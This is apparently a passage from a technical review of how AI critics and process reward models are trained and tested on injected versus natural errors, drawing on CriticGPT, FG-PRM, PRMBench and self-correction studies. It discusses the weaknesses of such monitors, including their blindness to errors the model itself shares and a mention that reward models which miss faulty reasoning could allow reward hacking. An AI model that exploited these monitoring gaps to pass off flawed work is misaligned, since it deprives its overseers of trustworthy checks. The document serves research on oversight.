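Without the search, CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT had learned to omit many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs. This is close to what Joshi and He's linear argument predicts. The ratings may have added to the effect, because when a critique mentions a different kind of problem from the inserted one, the contractor has no prepared description to check it against and may dismiss it as a nitpick.

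On the natural bugs, this version could be less comprehensive than the standard ChatGPT, which had more training. The researchers attribute this partly to the difference in training and partly to the critic making fewer comments, which were more often right. Searching for longer critiques made up for the loss.

McAleese and colleagues say that the inserted bugs were distributed quite differently from natural ones. They suggest training models to insert subtle bugs, which might resemble the errors ChatGPT usually makes more closely. They also note that their test code was short and that they didn't study bugs spread over many lines.

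Critics were little help on hard competition problems. The researchers sampled ChatGPT many times to get one solution that passed the tests and one that failed, then gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Showing them a critique of each solution made no significant difference. The failed solutions contained natural errors that were hard to catch. The experiment used an early critic that wrote only one critique per solution, without the search, whereas finding the solutions had taken many attempts, so giving the critic more computing power might have changed the result.

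### Test sets made of errors already caught

In the CriticGPT study, a rater had already caught each of the natural bugs. These bugs were less severe than the inserted ones and easier for people to spot.

Such a selection can inflate a critic's score. Suppose, for example, that a policy writes 60 obvious bugs and 40 subtle ones. A rater catches 90% of the obvious bugs and 20% of the subtle ones, while a critic catches 95% and 40%. Assume that the rater and the critic miss bugs independently within each kind.

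| | Obvious bugs | Subtle bugs | Critic's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the policy's bugs | 60 | 40 | 73% |
| Bugs the rater caught | 54 | 8 | 88% |
| Bugs the rater missed | 6 | 32 | 49% |

The critic's recall would be 88% on a test set built from the rater's findings, but the relevant figure is 49% if the critic is meant to find bugs that raters overlook.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured a gap of this kind in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* They collected 1,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from open-source projects, each with a known bug. In half of them, a human reviewer pointed out the bug before the project accepted the change. In the other half, the bug got through, and someone reported and fixed it later. The best review agent, running on Claude Opus 5, listed 79.6% of the bugs caught in review among its top five comments, but only 64.2% of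 those that got through.

Some of that difference may come from labeling, because the researchers used partly automatic methods to trace each later bug to the change that caused it. When they checked 40 bugs from both groups by hand, they judged 37 valid. The true difference could also be larger, since even the second group contains only bugs that someone eventually noticed.

Inserted bugs avoid this selection but may be the wrong kinds, so a developer has reason to test on both inserted and natural bugs.

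The CriticGPT study included one experiment on errors that people had missed. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't about code. When the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check, second raters who saw no critiques lowered the ratings of only 6% of the "flawless" answers by a similar amount. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because the first included only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and a critique can also persuade a reviewer that a minor flaw is serious. The critic clearly found some errors that the first raters had missed, but it is unknown how many others it missed too.

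OpenAI later built a code reviewer that can search a whole project and run its code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical deployment. They tested the new reviewer on problems that an earlier model had found and people had confirmed, so this test also leaves out problems that had gone unnoticed. The reviewer found more of the known problems in human-written code than in code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the difference grew when the reviewer had less time to reason.

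Codex and the reviewer use the same underlying model for different tasks, so this may mean that a model has more trouble catching its own errors. The evidence from everyday use is weaker. Authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on Codex's pull requests and 53% of its comments on people's. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both, but acknowledge that the two kinds of code may differ in other ways.

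### When the model inserts the bugs

Letting a model insert the errors is cheaper than hiring programmers, but it worked badly in one controlled test. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, present SCRIT, a method by which a model writes its own training critiques. They compared three ways of producing the critiques, using the same math problems and solutions and the same base model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct:

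- In bug injection, the model adds an error to a correct solution, then critiques and corrects the result.
- In direct critique, it reviews solutions that seven models wrote while trying to solve the problems.
- In contrastive critique, it reviews the same kind of solutions but first studies a correct one. The trained critic doesn't get this help when it is tested.

The table shows how often the critic's corrected solution reached the right answer, and the critic's F1 for locating the first error. This F1 differs from the standard ProcessBench score because it requires a valid correction and accepts a location one step off.

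| Training critiques | Correction accuracy | Error location F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 53.0% | 37.8% |
| Bug injection | 49.0% | Unstable |
| Direct critique | 55.1% | 38.7% |
| Contrastive critique | 58.3% | 45.1% |

Training on injected bugs left the model four points below its starting score, and its correction accuracy fell as the training data grew to 170,000 examples. Direct critique, which used natural errors, scored about six points higher than bug injection. This comparison is the best evidence on the effect of the errors' source, because neither method showed the critic a separate correct solution.

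Tang and colleagues blame the quality of the injected bugs, which were simple and repetitive, mostly basic arithmetic errors or mixed-up variables. In one example, the model misapplied an elementary property of absolute values, and in another it used the wrong price range. CriticGPT's contractors had to find bugs that a critic sometimes missed, but SCRIT's bug injection had no such check. This may partly explain why the results differ, though the subject and the training method may also have contributed. Human ratings guided CriticGPT's training, while SCRIT's critics imitated critiques that the model had written itself.

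SCRIT's gains were smallest on solutions by its own base model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. With contrastive critiques, correction accuracy on these solutions rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%, compared with a rise from 39.7% to 50.0% on a set of incorrect solutions. Many of the base model's solutions were already correct, which left less room for improvement, so the small gain isn't clear evidence that on-policy errors are harder to learn. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 examples, it mattered little which model had written the training solutions. Training on solutions from any one of the seven models instead of all seven lowered correction accuracy by at most 0.9 points.

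### Flaws written by experts

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. GPT-4 wrote flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions. Specialists, most of them with doctorates, then tried to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access. They revised 165 of the drafts and accepted 33 unchanged.

Another part of the collection contains natural errors, which GPT-4 made when answering medical exam questions. The researchers selected most of these questions because GPT-4 got them wrong, and clinicians described the problems in its reasoning. The table shows how five general-purpose models judged both sets. None had special training on inserted errors, so the results measure how difficult the errors are to judge, not whether training on inserted errors transfers to natural ones.

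| Model | Science, inserted: flawed solutions rejected | Science: correct solutions accepted | Medicine, natural: flawed solutions rejected | Medicine: correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8% | 37.7% | 56.2% | 93.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1% | 58.1% | 78.8% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 65.9% | 47.8% | 98.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 54.2% | 23.8% | 100% |
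| o3-mini | 95.8% | 55.5% | 78.1% | 100% |

Every model rejected more of the inserted flaws, which were in science solutions, than of the natural errors, which were in medical ones. But the models were much more likely to reject science solutions whether or not they were correct, for reasons that may have nothing to do with how the errors arose. They rejected between a third and nearly two thirds of the correct science solutions, while accepting almost all of the correct medical ones. The lower rejection rate for natural errors therefore doesn't show that they were harder to catch. Balanced accuracy was higher on the natural set for all five models, and for o3-mini it was 89%, compared with 76% on the inserted set.

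People had trouble catching the natural errors. A single clinician rejected only 44% of the flawed medical answers, so a test set limited to errors that one clinician caught would omit more than half of the flawed answers.

Recchia and colleagues also found that flaws are harder to identify when the conclusion is right. In a programming task, the models had to say what was wrong with GPT-4's explanations of whether a program worked. Across all the flawed explanations, o3-mini named the same problem as a human expert 59.9% of the time, but this fell to 23.6% for explanations with the right verdict and faulty reasoning. A human expert scored only 26.4% on these, so some of them may be ambiguous. The science flaws that specialists inserted all had to lead to a wrong answer, so that set can't test whether models catch faulty reasoning behind a right one.

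Comparisons between synthetic and real errors in code review can be just as hard to interpret. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's F1 fell from 0.85 on synthetic samples to 0.07 on real pull requests, and four other models scored even lower on the real ones. But the real changes were about 20 times larger and often involved several files, which could explain most of the drop.

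Wrong labels can also create an apparent gap. The hardware reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* at first appeared to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one specially trained generator, but this result came from faults in the simulation tests used to label the designs. The study also found a much smaller gap between mutations and real bugs, which is more trustworthy because it was measured on identical designs.

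### Training on inserted and natural errors side by side

*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the comparison missing from the CriticGPT study. The researchers trained two critics from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to detect mistakes in reading tables, such as citing a value from the wrong column or leaving out a row. One learned from mistakes, labeled by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that the larger Qwen3-8B made while answering questions about Wikipedia tables. The other learned from four types of mistake that the researchers inserted using rules.

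The researchers tested the critics on 3,600 passages from three models' answers to three sets of questions. The untrained model had an F1 of 69.5%. The critic trained on natural errors reached 78.2% and improved on every combination of model and question set, even though its training errors all came from one model and one question set. The critic trained on inserted errors improved mainly on passages from the same model or the same question set. Its performance declined on financial tables and on answers by Llama 4 Scout. They suggest that it had learned peculiarities of the inserted errors.

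The natural errors had one advantage unrelated to their origin, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet labeled both the training passages and, with access to the correct answers, the test passages. The critic trained on its labels could therefore score higher by reproducing its labeling patterns, including its mistakes. A manual check found that the test labels were about 93% accurate, so some of the critic's gain could have come from matching incorrect labels. The shared labeler is less likely to explain why inserted errors helped in familiar settings and did harm in unfamiliar ones.

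The researchers also used the critic trained on natural errors to reject faulty passages while a model was answering, so that the model would try again. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, this cut the share of answers with a table-reading mistake from 46.0% to 30.6% and raised accuracy from 49.5% to 54.0%. The model's weights didn't change, so it couldn't learn which mistakes the critic misses.

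## Process reward models trained on injected reasoning errors

A PRM scores every step, so a flawed training solution has to show where the reasoning went wrong. Chi and Wang also require that the faulty step not follow from the steps before it, and that the later steps follow from the error.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* gives a common training objective that shows why the location matters. If r_t is the probability the PRM assigns to step t being correct, the log-probability that the first error is at step j is

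log p(j) = log(1 − r_j) + Σ_{t<j} log r_t.

Suppose the PRM gives the first three steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of being correct. Its implied probability that the first error is at step 3 is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 50%. Training the PRM with step 3 labeled as the first error raises the first two probabilities and lowers the third. If the first error was actually at step 2, the same update trains the PRM to accept a wrong step.

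Some PRMs also train on the steps after the error, which don't appear in this formula. In the pens problem, the altered solution whose later steps weren't recomputed still ends with 96 − 24 = 72, and labeling that line wrong would teach the PRM to reject a correct calculation. Later steps also matter when developers rank whole solutions by the score of the last step, because a PRM whose scores rise again after an error will rank the flawed solution highly.

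### Six kinds of inserted error

Li, Du and Luo (2024), in *Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Language Model Mathematical Reasoning*, trained a set of six PRMs called FG-PRM, each to detect one kind of error. To make the training data, they first had Llama 3 70B check whether a step in a correct solution suited a given kind of error. A step of pure arithmetic, for example, contains no real-world fact to falsify. The model then read the problem and the correct steps so far, and wrote a next step containing the error. They prompted it only for that step, so this method produces a first error but no later steps that build on it.

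The researchers made 12,000 examples, balanced across the six error categories, and held out 5% for testing. For natural errors, they had GPT-3.5 solve problems from MATH, and three graduate students labeled the steps using the same categories. The table gives standard F1, based on precision and recall, for FG-PRM and for GPT-3.5 prompted as a detector.

| Kind of error | Example | FG-PRM: synthetic | FG-PRM: natural | GPT-3.5: synthetic | GPT-3.5: natural |
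|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the problem | Giving away 3 apples instead of 2 | 48.8% | 52.6% | 41.5% | 44.2% |
| Contradicts an earlier step | Stating that a week has 7 days, then multiplying by 6 | 54.9% | 57.5% | 52.2% | 55.2% |
| Ignores an instruction | Answering 0.25 when asked for a fraction | 52.9% | 51.3% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Wrong calculation or inference | 2 × (4 + 3) = 16 | 39.8% | 37.7% | 36.0% | 37.7% |
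| False fact | Sydney is the capital of Australia | 42.2% | 42.6% | 42.8% | 48.7% |
| Invented fact | A population figure for Atlantis | 60.8% | 48.4% | 90.0% | 84.0% |
| Average | | 49.9% | 48.4% | 51.3% | 53.1% |

FG-PRM's transfer gap is 1.5 points, far smaller than the gaps in summarization. The whole gap comes from the invented-facts category. The prompt for that category included examples such as a "Grand Treaty of Lisbon" of 1875, and a policy is unlikely to make that kind of error when solving an equation.

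The small gap is less encouraging than it looks, because FG-PRM wasn't very good at finding synthetic errors either. Its average precision on them was 48%, so about half of its alarms were false. The natural errors also seem to have been slightly easier, since GPT-3.5 did better on them in every category except invented facts. In the other five, FG-PRM's average lead over GPT-3.5 shrank from 4.2 points on synthetic errors to 1.0 on natural ones. Its lead over Claude 3 Haiku, another prompted model, shrank from 8.2 to 5.2. Training on injected errors may have helped less with natural errors than the raw gap suggests. With about 50 natural solutions per category, though, differences this small could be due to chance.

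A solution that Li and colleagues use to illustrate FG-PRM's strengths also shows a weakness. The solution calculates the surface area of a box with edges of 5, 7 and 11, and one step gives 2 × 5 × 7 as 74 instead of 70. FG-PRM rated this step 0.87, or almost certainly correct, and flagged the next one. This would count as a miss on ProcessBench, which requires identifying the first error.

Llama 3 70B also wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and each PRM chose one. The table shows how often the chosen answer was right. The PRMs in the first four rows all started from Longformer, a small language model.

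| Selection method | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on human step labels | 89% | 53% |
| PRM trained on rollout labels | 91% | 54% |
| Six PRMs trained on injected errors | 94% | 57% |
| One PRM trained on the same injected errors | 90% | 54% |
| Most common answer, without a PRM | 88% | 48% |

Rollout labels rate a step by how often solutions continued from it reach the right answer. The PRM trained on them also had 12,000 examples, so this is one of the few comparisons of label sources with the same starting model and a similar amount of data. The six PRMs trained on injected errors did best, but a single PRM trained on those errors did about as well as the other two, so much of the advantage may come from combining six PRMs. The single PRM was also at a disadvantage because errors of any one kind were rare in its training data and it tended to predict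 "no error".

### Errors in a chain of logic

Chi and Wang trade realistic subject matter for more reliable labels. Their program builds a correct chain by working backward from a target conclusion, choosing rules and facts that lead to it, while a symbolic prover checks every step. The program then inserts an error, confirms that the altered conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps, and recomputes the rest of the chain. In about a fifth of the training set, the errors are in the structure of the argument, such as circular reasoning or using a rule backward, so the program checks the order and direction of the reasoning instead. Finally, it translates both chains into prose, using the same background story and the same wording for each fact.

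One example concerns a fictional baker called Monkey Buns. The rule is that he is cheerful if either baking brings him joy or he makes animal-shaped pastries, but not both. He is gloomy, so both are true or both are false. The correct chain first establishes that he makes the pastries and then concludes that baking brings him joy, while the flawed chain asserts the conclusion without the first step.

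The last two steps are identical in both chains, and both reach the right conclusion. But Chi and Wang's training labels mark every step from the first error onward as wrong, so the same two lines are labeled correct in one solution and wrong in the other. This makes it harder for the PRM to learn a shortcut from the wording of a step, since only the earlier steps explain the difference. However, this labeling also teaches a strict standard. The missing fact follows from information already available, and a person checking a mathematical solution might not object to the omission. ProcessBench instructed its annotators to count a missing justification as an error only if it affected the solution's validity.

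Chi and Wang trained PRMs from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 20,000 examples. They tested each PRM using best-of-8, in which the original model wrote eight answers to every question and the PRM chose one, ranking the answers by their weakest step. The answers contained the original model's own mistakes, so this tests the PRM on natural, on-policy errors. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of reasoning questions, including HANS.

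| Selection method | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Original model as the scorer | 0.528 | 0.567 |
| Best scorer adapted on other data | 0.575 | 0.610 |
| PRM trained on injected errors | 0.591 | 0.615 |
| Most common answer | 0.574 or 0.609 | 0.540 |

Training on injected errors helped in both cases, though for Qwen the PRM barely outperformed a scorer adapted to mathematics. At least one of Qwen's eight answers was right for 80% of the questions, so a perfect scorer would have reached 80%. The PRM closed only about a fifth of the gap between the original scorer and that limit.

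For Llama, it is unclear whether the PRM beat choosing the most common answer. Chi and Wang report an average of 0.574 for that method, but the seven scores they list average 0.609, which is higher than the PRM's average. The listed scores also contain an error. On questions about the order of events, the most common answer is reported as right 72.0% of the time, but at least one of the eight answers was right only 60.4% of the time.

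ProcessBench tests more directly whether the PRM can find natural errors. The original Llama model had an average F1 of 4.1. Training on 5,000 injected errors raised this to 10.0, and training on 20,000 raised it to 19.2. The improvement shows some transfer from invented stories about bakers to natural mathematical errors, but the low starting score makes the transfer look larger than it is. A scorer that accepts 95% of correct solutions and finds 2% of the errors has an F1 of about 4, so part of the gain may come from learning to reject steps at all. On OlympiadBench, one of the four problem sets, training on the first 5,000 examples lowered F1 from 5.3 to 4.1.

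The injected errors may not be the cause of the low final score of 19.2, because the test switched from logic to mathematics as well as from synthetic to natural errors. Chi and Wang also don't report how well their PRM finds new errors made by their own program, so its transfer gap is unknown.

### How other training labels compare

Other PRMs have much higher ProcessBench scores. The table averages F1 over the benchmark's four problem sets.

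| Training labels | Starting model | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Injected errors in logic | Llama 3.1 8B | 19.2 |
| Final answers only | Qwen3-4B | 37.6 |
| Human labels for each step | Qwen3-4B | 56.6 |
| Human step labels and final answers, combined by a new method | Qwen3-4B | 65.8 |
| None; the original model's own judgments | Qwen2.5-14B | 37.2 |
| None; a PRM trained on those judgments | Qwen2.5-14B | 48.4 |
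| Automatic step labels, filtered for agreement | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 70.5 |

Comparisons between PRMs reveal little about the labels unless the PRMs share a starting model. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports the three Qwen3-4B results, in which training on human step labels beat training on final answers by 19 points, even though the researchers used only a fifth of the available human-labeled data. In the two Qwen2.5-14B results, from *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, a PRM trained without any labels scored 11 points higher than its starting model.

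None of these is a fair comparison for the PRM trained on injected errors, because it started from a different model and its training data contained no mathematics. A fair test would train Llama 3.1 8B separately on injected errors, human labels and rollout labels, with the same number of mathematical solutions each time. Zheng and colleagues found that the existing PRMs they tested, including several trained on rollout labels, did worse on ProcessBench than one they fine-tuned on human labels. They suggest that automatic labeling methods may not generalize well to harder problems.

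FG-PRM's results can't settle the question either, because choosing the best of several answers is a poor measure of error detection. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, the PRM trained on human step labels was much better at finding errors than the one trained on final-answer labels, but the answers it chose were right less often (69.1% versus 73.9%). A selector can do well by recognizing answers that are likely to be right, without identifying the wrong steps in the others.

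Best-of-8 may also show little difference between PRMs when the policy is strong. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compared ten PRMs on solutions by a math-specialized Qwen model. Some were trained on human labels, some on final answers or rollouts, and one without labels. Their average accuracies all fell between 60.0% and 60.8%, although a perfect selector would have reached 69.1%.

### Tests made of injected errors

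A PRM's score can also depend on whether the test uses injected or natural errors. The errors in PRMBench and Socratic-PRMBench are synthetic, while those in ProcessBench are natural. Injection lets the designers cover rare kinds of error and report each separately, but their choices determine what counts as an error.

In PRMBench, almost a quarter of the examples test whether a PRM can detect redundant or circular reasoning. Song and colleagues acknowledge that redundant steps don't make a solution incorrect. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had an F1 of 70.5 on ProcessBench, scored 71.8 on false statements but only 49.0 on redundancy, about the same as guessing. Its overall score was 65.5, slightly below GPT-4o's 66.8, and almost all of that difference came from redundant and circular steps. On the four categories that test whether statements are sound, the two models scored 71.0 and 70.9, respectively.

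The injected errors also affect unusually few of the later steps. In PRMBench's category for false statements, solutions average 13.8 steps, with the first error at step 8.0 and 2.8 wrong steps, so about four of the steps after the first error are labeled correct. A policy that makes a mistake at step 8 is more likely to build the rest of its solution on that mistake. The errors in Socratic-PRMBench are similarly contained.

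Natural errors tend to come earlier than those in Song and colleagues' test. In ProcessBench, many are in the first four steps on easier problems and between the second and sixth steps on Olympiad problems. Song and colleagues found that several PRMs, including Math-Shepherd, which was trained on rollout labels, were better at catching later errors. Their test could therefore overstate how well such PRMs catch a policy's early mistakes. The prompted commercial models were about equally accurate at every position.

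The two benchmarks use different scoring methods, so only their rankings of the detectors can be compared. The next table shows PRMBench scores alongside the broad ordering Zheng and colleagues report. QwQ-32B-Preview, o1-mini and GPT-4o are general models prompted as critics, and the other two are PRMs.

| Detectors compared | PRMBench scores | Higher on ProcessBench | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
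| o1-mini and QwQ-32B-Preview | 68.8 and 63.6 | o1-mini | Yes |
| GPT-4o and QwQ-32B-Preview | 66.8 and 63.6 | About equal | Roughly |
| GPT-4o and Skywork-PRM-7B | 66.8 and 65.1 | GPT-4o | Yes |
| QwQ-32B-Preview and Math-Shepherd | 63.6 and 47.0 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Yes |
| QwQ-32B-Preview and Skywork-PRM-7B | 63.6 and 65.1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | No |

The benchmarks give mostly consistent results where detectors differ widely, but not for QwQ-32B-Preview and Skywork-PRM-7B, which had similar scores on PRMBench. The table covers only five detectors, and o1-mini's PRMBench score comes from a shortened version with 394 examples. These results suggest that injected errors can distinguish a good detector from a bad one, but give little support for using them to choose between two good ones.

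A detector's overall score can also hide a strong tendency to accept steps, whether or not they are correct. On PRMBench, one PRM built from Llama accepted 95.0% of the correct steps but rejected only 13.0% of the flawed ones. GPT-4o was more balanced, accepting 82.9% of the correct steps and rejecting 58.2% of the flawed ones.

Song and colleagues also compared how PRMBench and best-of-8 selection rank PRMs, and found almost no relationship (Somers' D, a measure of rank agreement that runs from −1 to 1, was −0.05). Math-Shepherd scored below chance on PRMBench but had slightly higher best-of-8 accuracy than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The researchers see this as a sign that PRMs overlook faulty reasoning behind correct answers, which could lead to reward hacking. That may be right, but the seven PRMs' best-of-8 accuracies were all between 72.7% and 75.1%, so their order could be largely noise.

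### Prompted models as the alternative

Zheng and colleagues found that general language models prompted as critics did better on natural errors than the PRMs available in 2024. Chi and Wang tested newer PRMs on 100 of their own logic chains, each with seven to ten steps.

| Prompted model | Found the first error | Judged individual steps correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 82.5% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5 | 57.5% | 86.6% |
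| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | 47.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.3% | 63.2% |

Chi and Wang conclude from the difference between the columns that finding the first error is a separate skill from judging steps. The difference could also arise because finding a first error at step 4 requires a model to judge four steps in a row correctly. If Gemini 3.1 were right about each step 94.1% of the time, independently, it would find such an error 78% of the time. The same calculation gives 56% for GPT-5. Both figures are close to the measured ones.

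These scores measure how well the models detect injected errors, some of which are harmless repetitions or omissions. They don't measure how often the same models would find the mistakes a policy makes on its own.

Capable models can find reasoning errors when prompted, but a small PRM is still useful because it can score every step in a single pass, while a prompted critic has to write out its analysis. That matters in reinforcement learning, which can require scores for millions of steps. Still, a PRM trained on injected errors should at least beat its own starting model prompted to find errors. Neither the FG-PRM paper nor Chi and Wang report that comparison.

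Developers can also have a strong model label a policy's natural errors and train a small PRM on those labels, as in the table-reading experiment where Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the labels. This weakens the main argument for injection, which is that natural errors are expensive to label. But the PRM learns to accept whatever errors the labeling model misses. Injected errors avoid this problem if no model filters them first, because their labels don't depend on a model's ability to find them.

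## Why covering the real errors may not be enough

Training a detector on the same kinds of errors the policy makes may not be enough for it to catch them. Wu and colleagues built an injector that could reproduce almost every multiplication error their models made, but the models trained with it were still much worse at handling natural errors than injected ones. This is only indirect evidence about detectors, because the models corrected their own solutions and the study had no separate reward model or critic.

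### Training models to admit mistakes

The researchers trained three small language models (Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion each) to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles step by step. One version of each model trained only on correct solutions. The other also trained on solutions with injected errors, each followed by an admission ("Ah! I made a mistake") and the correct step. For example, an injected false carry could change the result of 9872 + 86380 from 96252 to 106252. The training loss excluded the wrong step, so the model practiced recognizing and repairing errors but not making them.

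The researchers tested a model by cutting off a flawed solution right after its first wrong step and having the model continue. The model counted as recognizing the error if it wrote the admission next, and as correcting it if the step after that was right. The natural errors came from the version trained only on correct solutions.

| Model, task and measure | Injected errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
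| Qwen, Sudoku: recognized | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication: recognized | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication: recognized | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication: corrected | 99% | 40% |

Training on injected errors raised accuracy by less than 5 points on multiplication, and on Sudoku by roughly 10 points for Qwen and Llama but not at all for Gemma. Giving the admission and correction more weight in training made no significant difference, and neither did more varied sampling at test time. Language models used to write the errors often announced that they were making a mistake or made implausible ones.

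### What the injector matched

To measure coverage, Wu and colleagues took multiplication solutions with natural errors, cut each one off just before the first wrong step, and had the injector produce 10,000 wrong versions of that step. Depending on the model, at least one version exactly matched the natural error in 95% to 99% of cases. This test is lenient, because an error with only a 3 in 10,000 chance per draw would turn up in 95% of such trials. More convincingly, the injector had more than a 15% chance of producing the exact error in a single draw for 70% of Qwen's errors and 30% of Gemma's.

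The researchers measured coverage only for multiplication, but the largest drop was on Sudoku. Half of the injected Sudoku errors were invalid moves, and the other half filled a cell that still had more than one possible number. A mismatch between the injected errors and the natural ones could explain much of that drop. Gemma's drop on multiplication is better evidence that coverage isn't enough, since the injector reproduced 99% of Gemma's errors on that task.

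The coverage test also gave the injector the location of the error. In training, the injector chose steps at random, whereas the location of natural errors depends on context. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) attributes most of the wrong digits in language models' sums to a wrong internal carry, and whether a column needs a carry depends on the digits to its right. The injector also made carry errors, but it placed them regardless of whether the model would have had trouble with that sum.

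Suppose 90% of a policy's steps are easy, with an error rate of 0.1%, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 30%. Each step has only one plausible wrong result, which the injector always produces, so the injected errors cover all the real ones. A checker with the same error rates redoes each step and flags any result that differs from its own.

- If the injector places errors at random, the checker catches 0.9 × 99.9% + 0.1 × 70% ≈ 97% of them.
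- About 97% of the natural errors are on hard steps. If the checker's mistakes are independent of the policy's, it catches about 71% of the natural errors.
- If the checker always makes the same mistakes as the policy, it catches none of them.

Placement alone therefore lowers recall from 97% to 71%. The rest of the drop depends on whether the checker and the policy make mistakes on the same steps, which is the shared-belief explanation. A "belief" here is a result that a model reliably computes. A checker built from the policy may compute the same wrong result and so not flag it.

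### Telling the explanations apart

Wu and colleagues' results have at least three possible explanations. The models may have had too little training in spotting errors in the contexts where natural ones occur. The steps they misjudged may be hard for any model of that size to check. Or the models may have shared the beliefs that produced the errors.

Two further experiments would help separate these. One would build the detector on a different, equally capable model, train it on the same injected errors, and test it on the same natural errors. The other would keep the original model but inject the training errors at the kinds of steps where that model tends to go wrong.

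| Explanation | Detector built on another model | Training errors placed where the policy goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Too little practice in the right contexts | Still misses the natural errors | Recognition improves |
| Steps that are hard to check | Still misses the natural errors | Little change |
| Shared beliefs | Catches many more | Little change |

The second experiment is less decisive, because training on corrected hard steps could also change the model's beliefs by teaching it the right results. Wu and colleagues report that more complex ways of choosing where to put the errors didn't help. That counts somewhat against the first explanation, though more complex ways don't necessarily put errors where the model is weak.

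They also tested the second explanation, that the reward models miss natural errors because checking is difficult. Checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it, but checking a Sudoku move is easier than finding one. The reward models still missed natural errors on Sudoku, so difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Some of the models' failed corrections point to shared beliefs. When Qwen failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it repeated the original wrong step in 25% of cases. The researchers also write that models that admitted a mistake but didn't fix it almost always repeated it, which doesn't fit the 25% figure. Qwen recognized but failed to correct 38% of the natural errors, so it should have repeated nearly that many, but a quarter of the 60% it left uncorrected is only 15%. Whichever is right, some admissions seem to have been a learned phrase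 that didn't come with a new result.

### Looking inside the model

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, so it can show whether a model that gives a wrong answer also holds information about the right one. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) pretrained small models on program-generated math problems. The models' most common mistake was to start calculating a quantity before they had worked out everything it depends on. A probe that predicted whether a quantity was ready to calculate was 99% accurate across all the quantities in a problem, but only about 60% accurate on the models' actual first mistakes.

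Ye and colleagues emphasize that mistakes can often be detected from the model's internal state, but the drop from 99% to 60% matters more for someone building a detector. The model makes these mistakes when it has already treated a quantity as ready, so its internal state is most likely to be misleading in these cases.

Other results are harder to reconcile with shared beliefs. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) used probes to predict whether Gemma 2 2B would get the first digit of a three-digit sum right. The probes were more than 90% accurate on a set balanced between right and wrong answers. Probes trained on these sums were also more than 80% accurate on the steps of addition word problems. The model's activations therefore contained information about the correct result even when its answer was wrong. These probes learned from the model's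 own labeled errors, so they don't show that training on injected errors would be enough to find this information.

A model can also miss an error without sharing any false belief. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models, including the Qwen model that Wu and colleagues used, solutions to simple addition problems. A typical flawed solution contained the line 5 + 8 = 16 but ended with the correct answer, that Jane has 13 apples. The models could detect such errors, though some much more reliably than others. When the final answer was also 16, all four had great difficulty. One general-purpose Qwen model classified only about 12% of these cases correctly, even though all four models could add the numbers perfectly.

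Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this to parts of the network that check whether digits match. These parts are in the middle layers, but the correct sum only becomes available in later layers. Copying information from a late layer into an early one raised the Qwen model's accuracy on consistent errors by about 81 points. This mechanism would help a model catch injected errors that contradict the rest of a solution, but the model would miss natural errors that the solution carries through. The mechanism alone is unlikely to explain Wu and colleagues' results, because they cut each solution off at the first wrong step, before anything later could contradict it.

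### Errors presented as someone else's

Models may also be reluctant to correct text that they appear to have written. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own partly written answer. He defined the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

If a model reaches the right answer 21% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, its blind spot is 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without special reasoning training. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, which suggests that these models could often correct the error but didn't start doing so on their own. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

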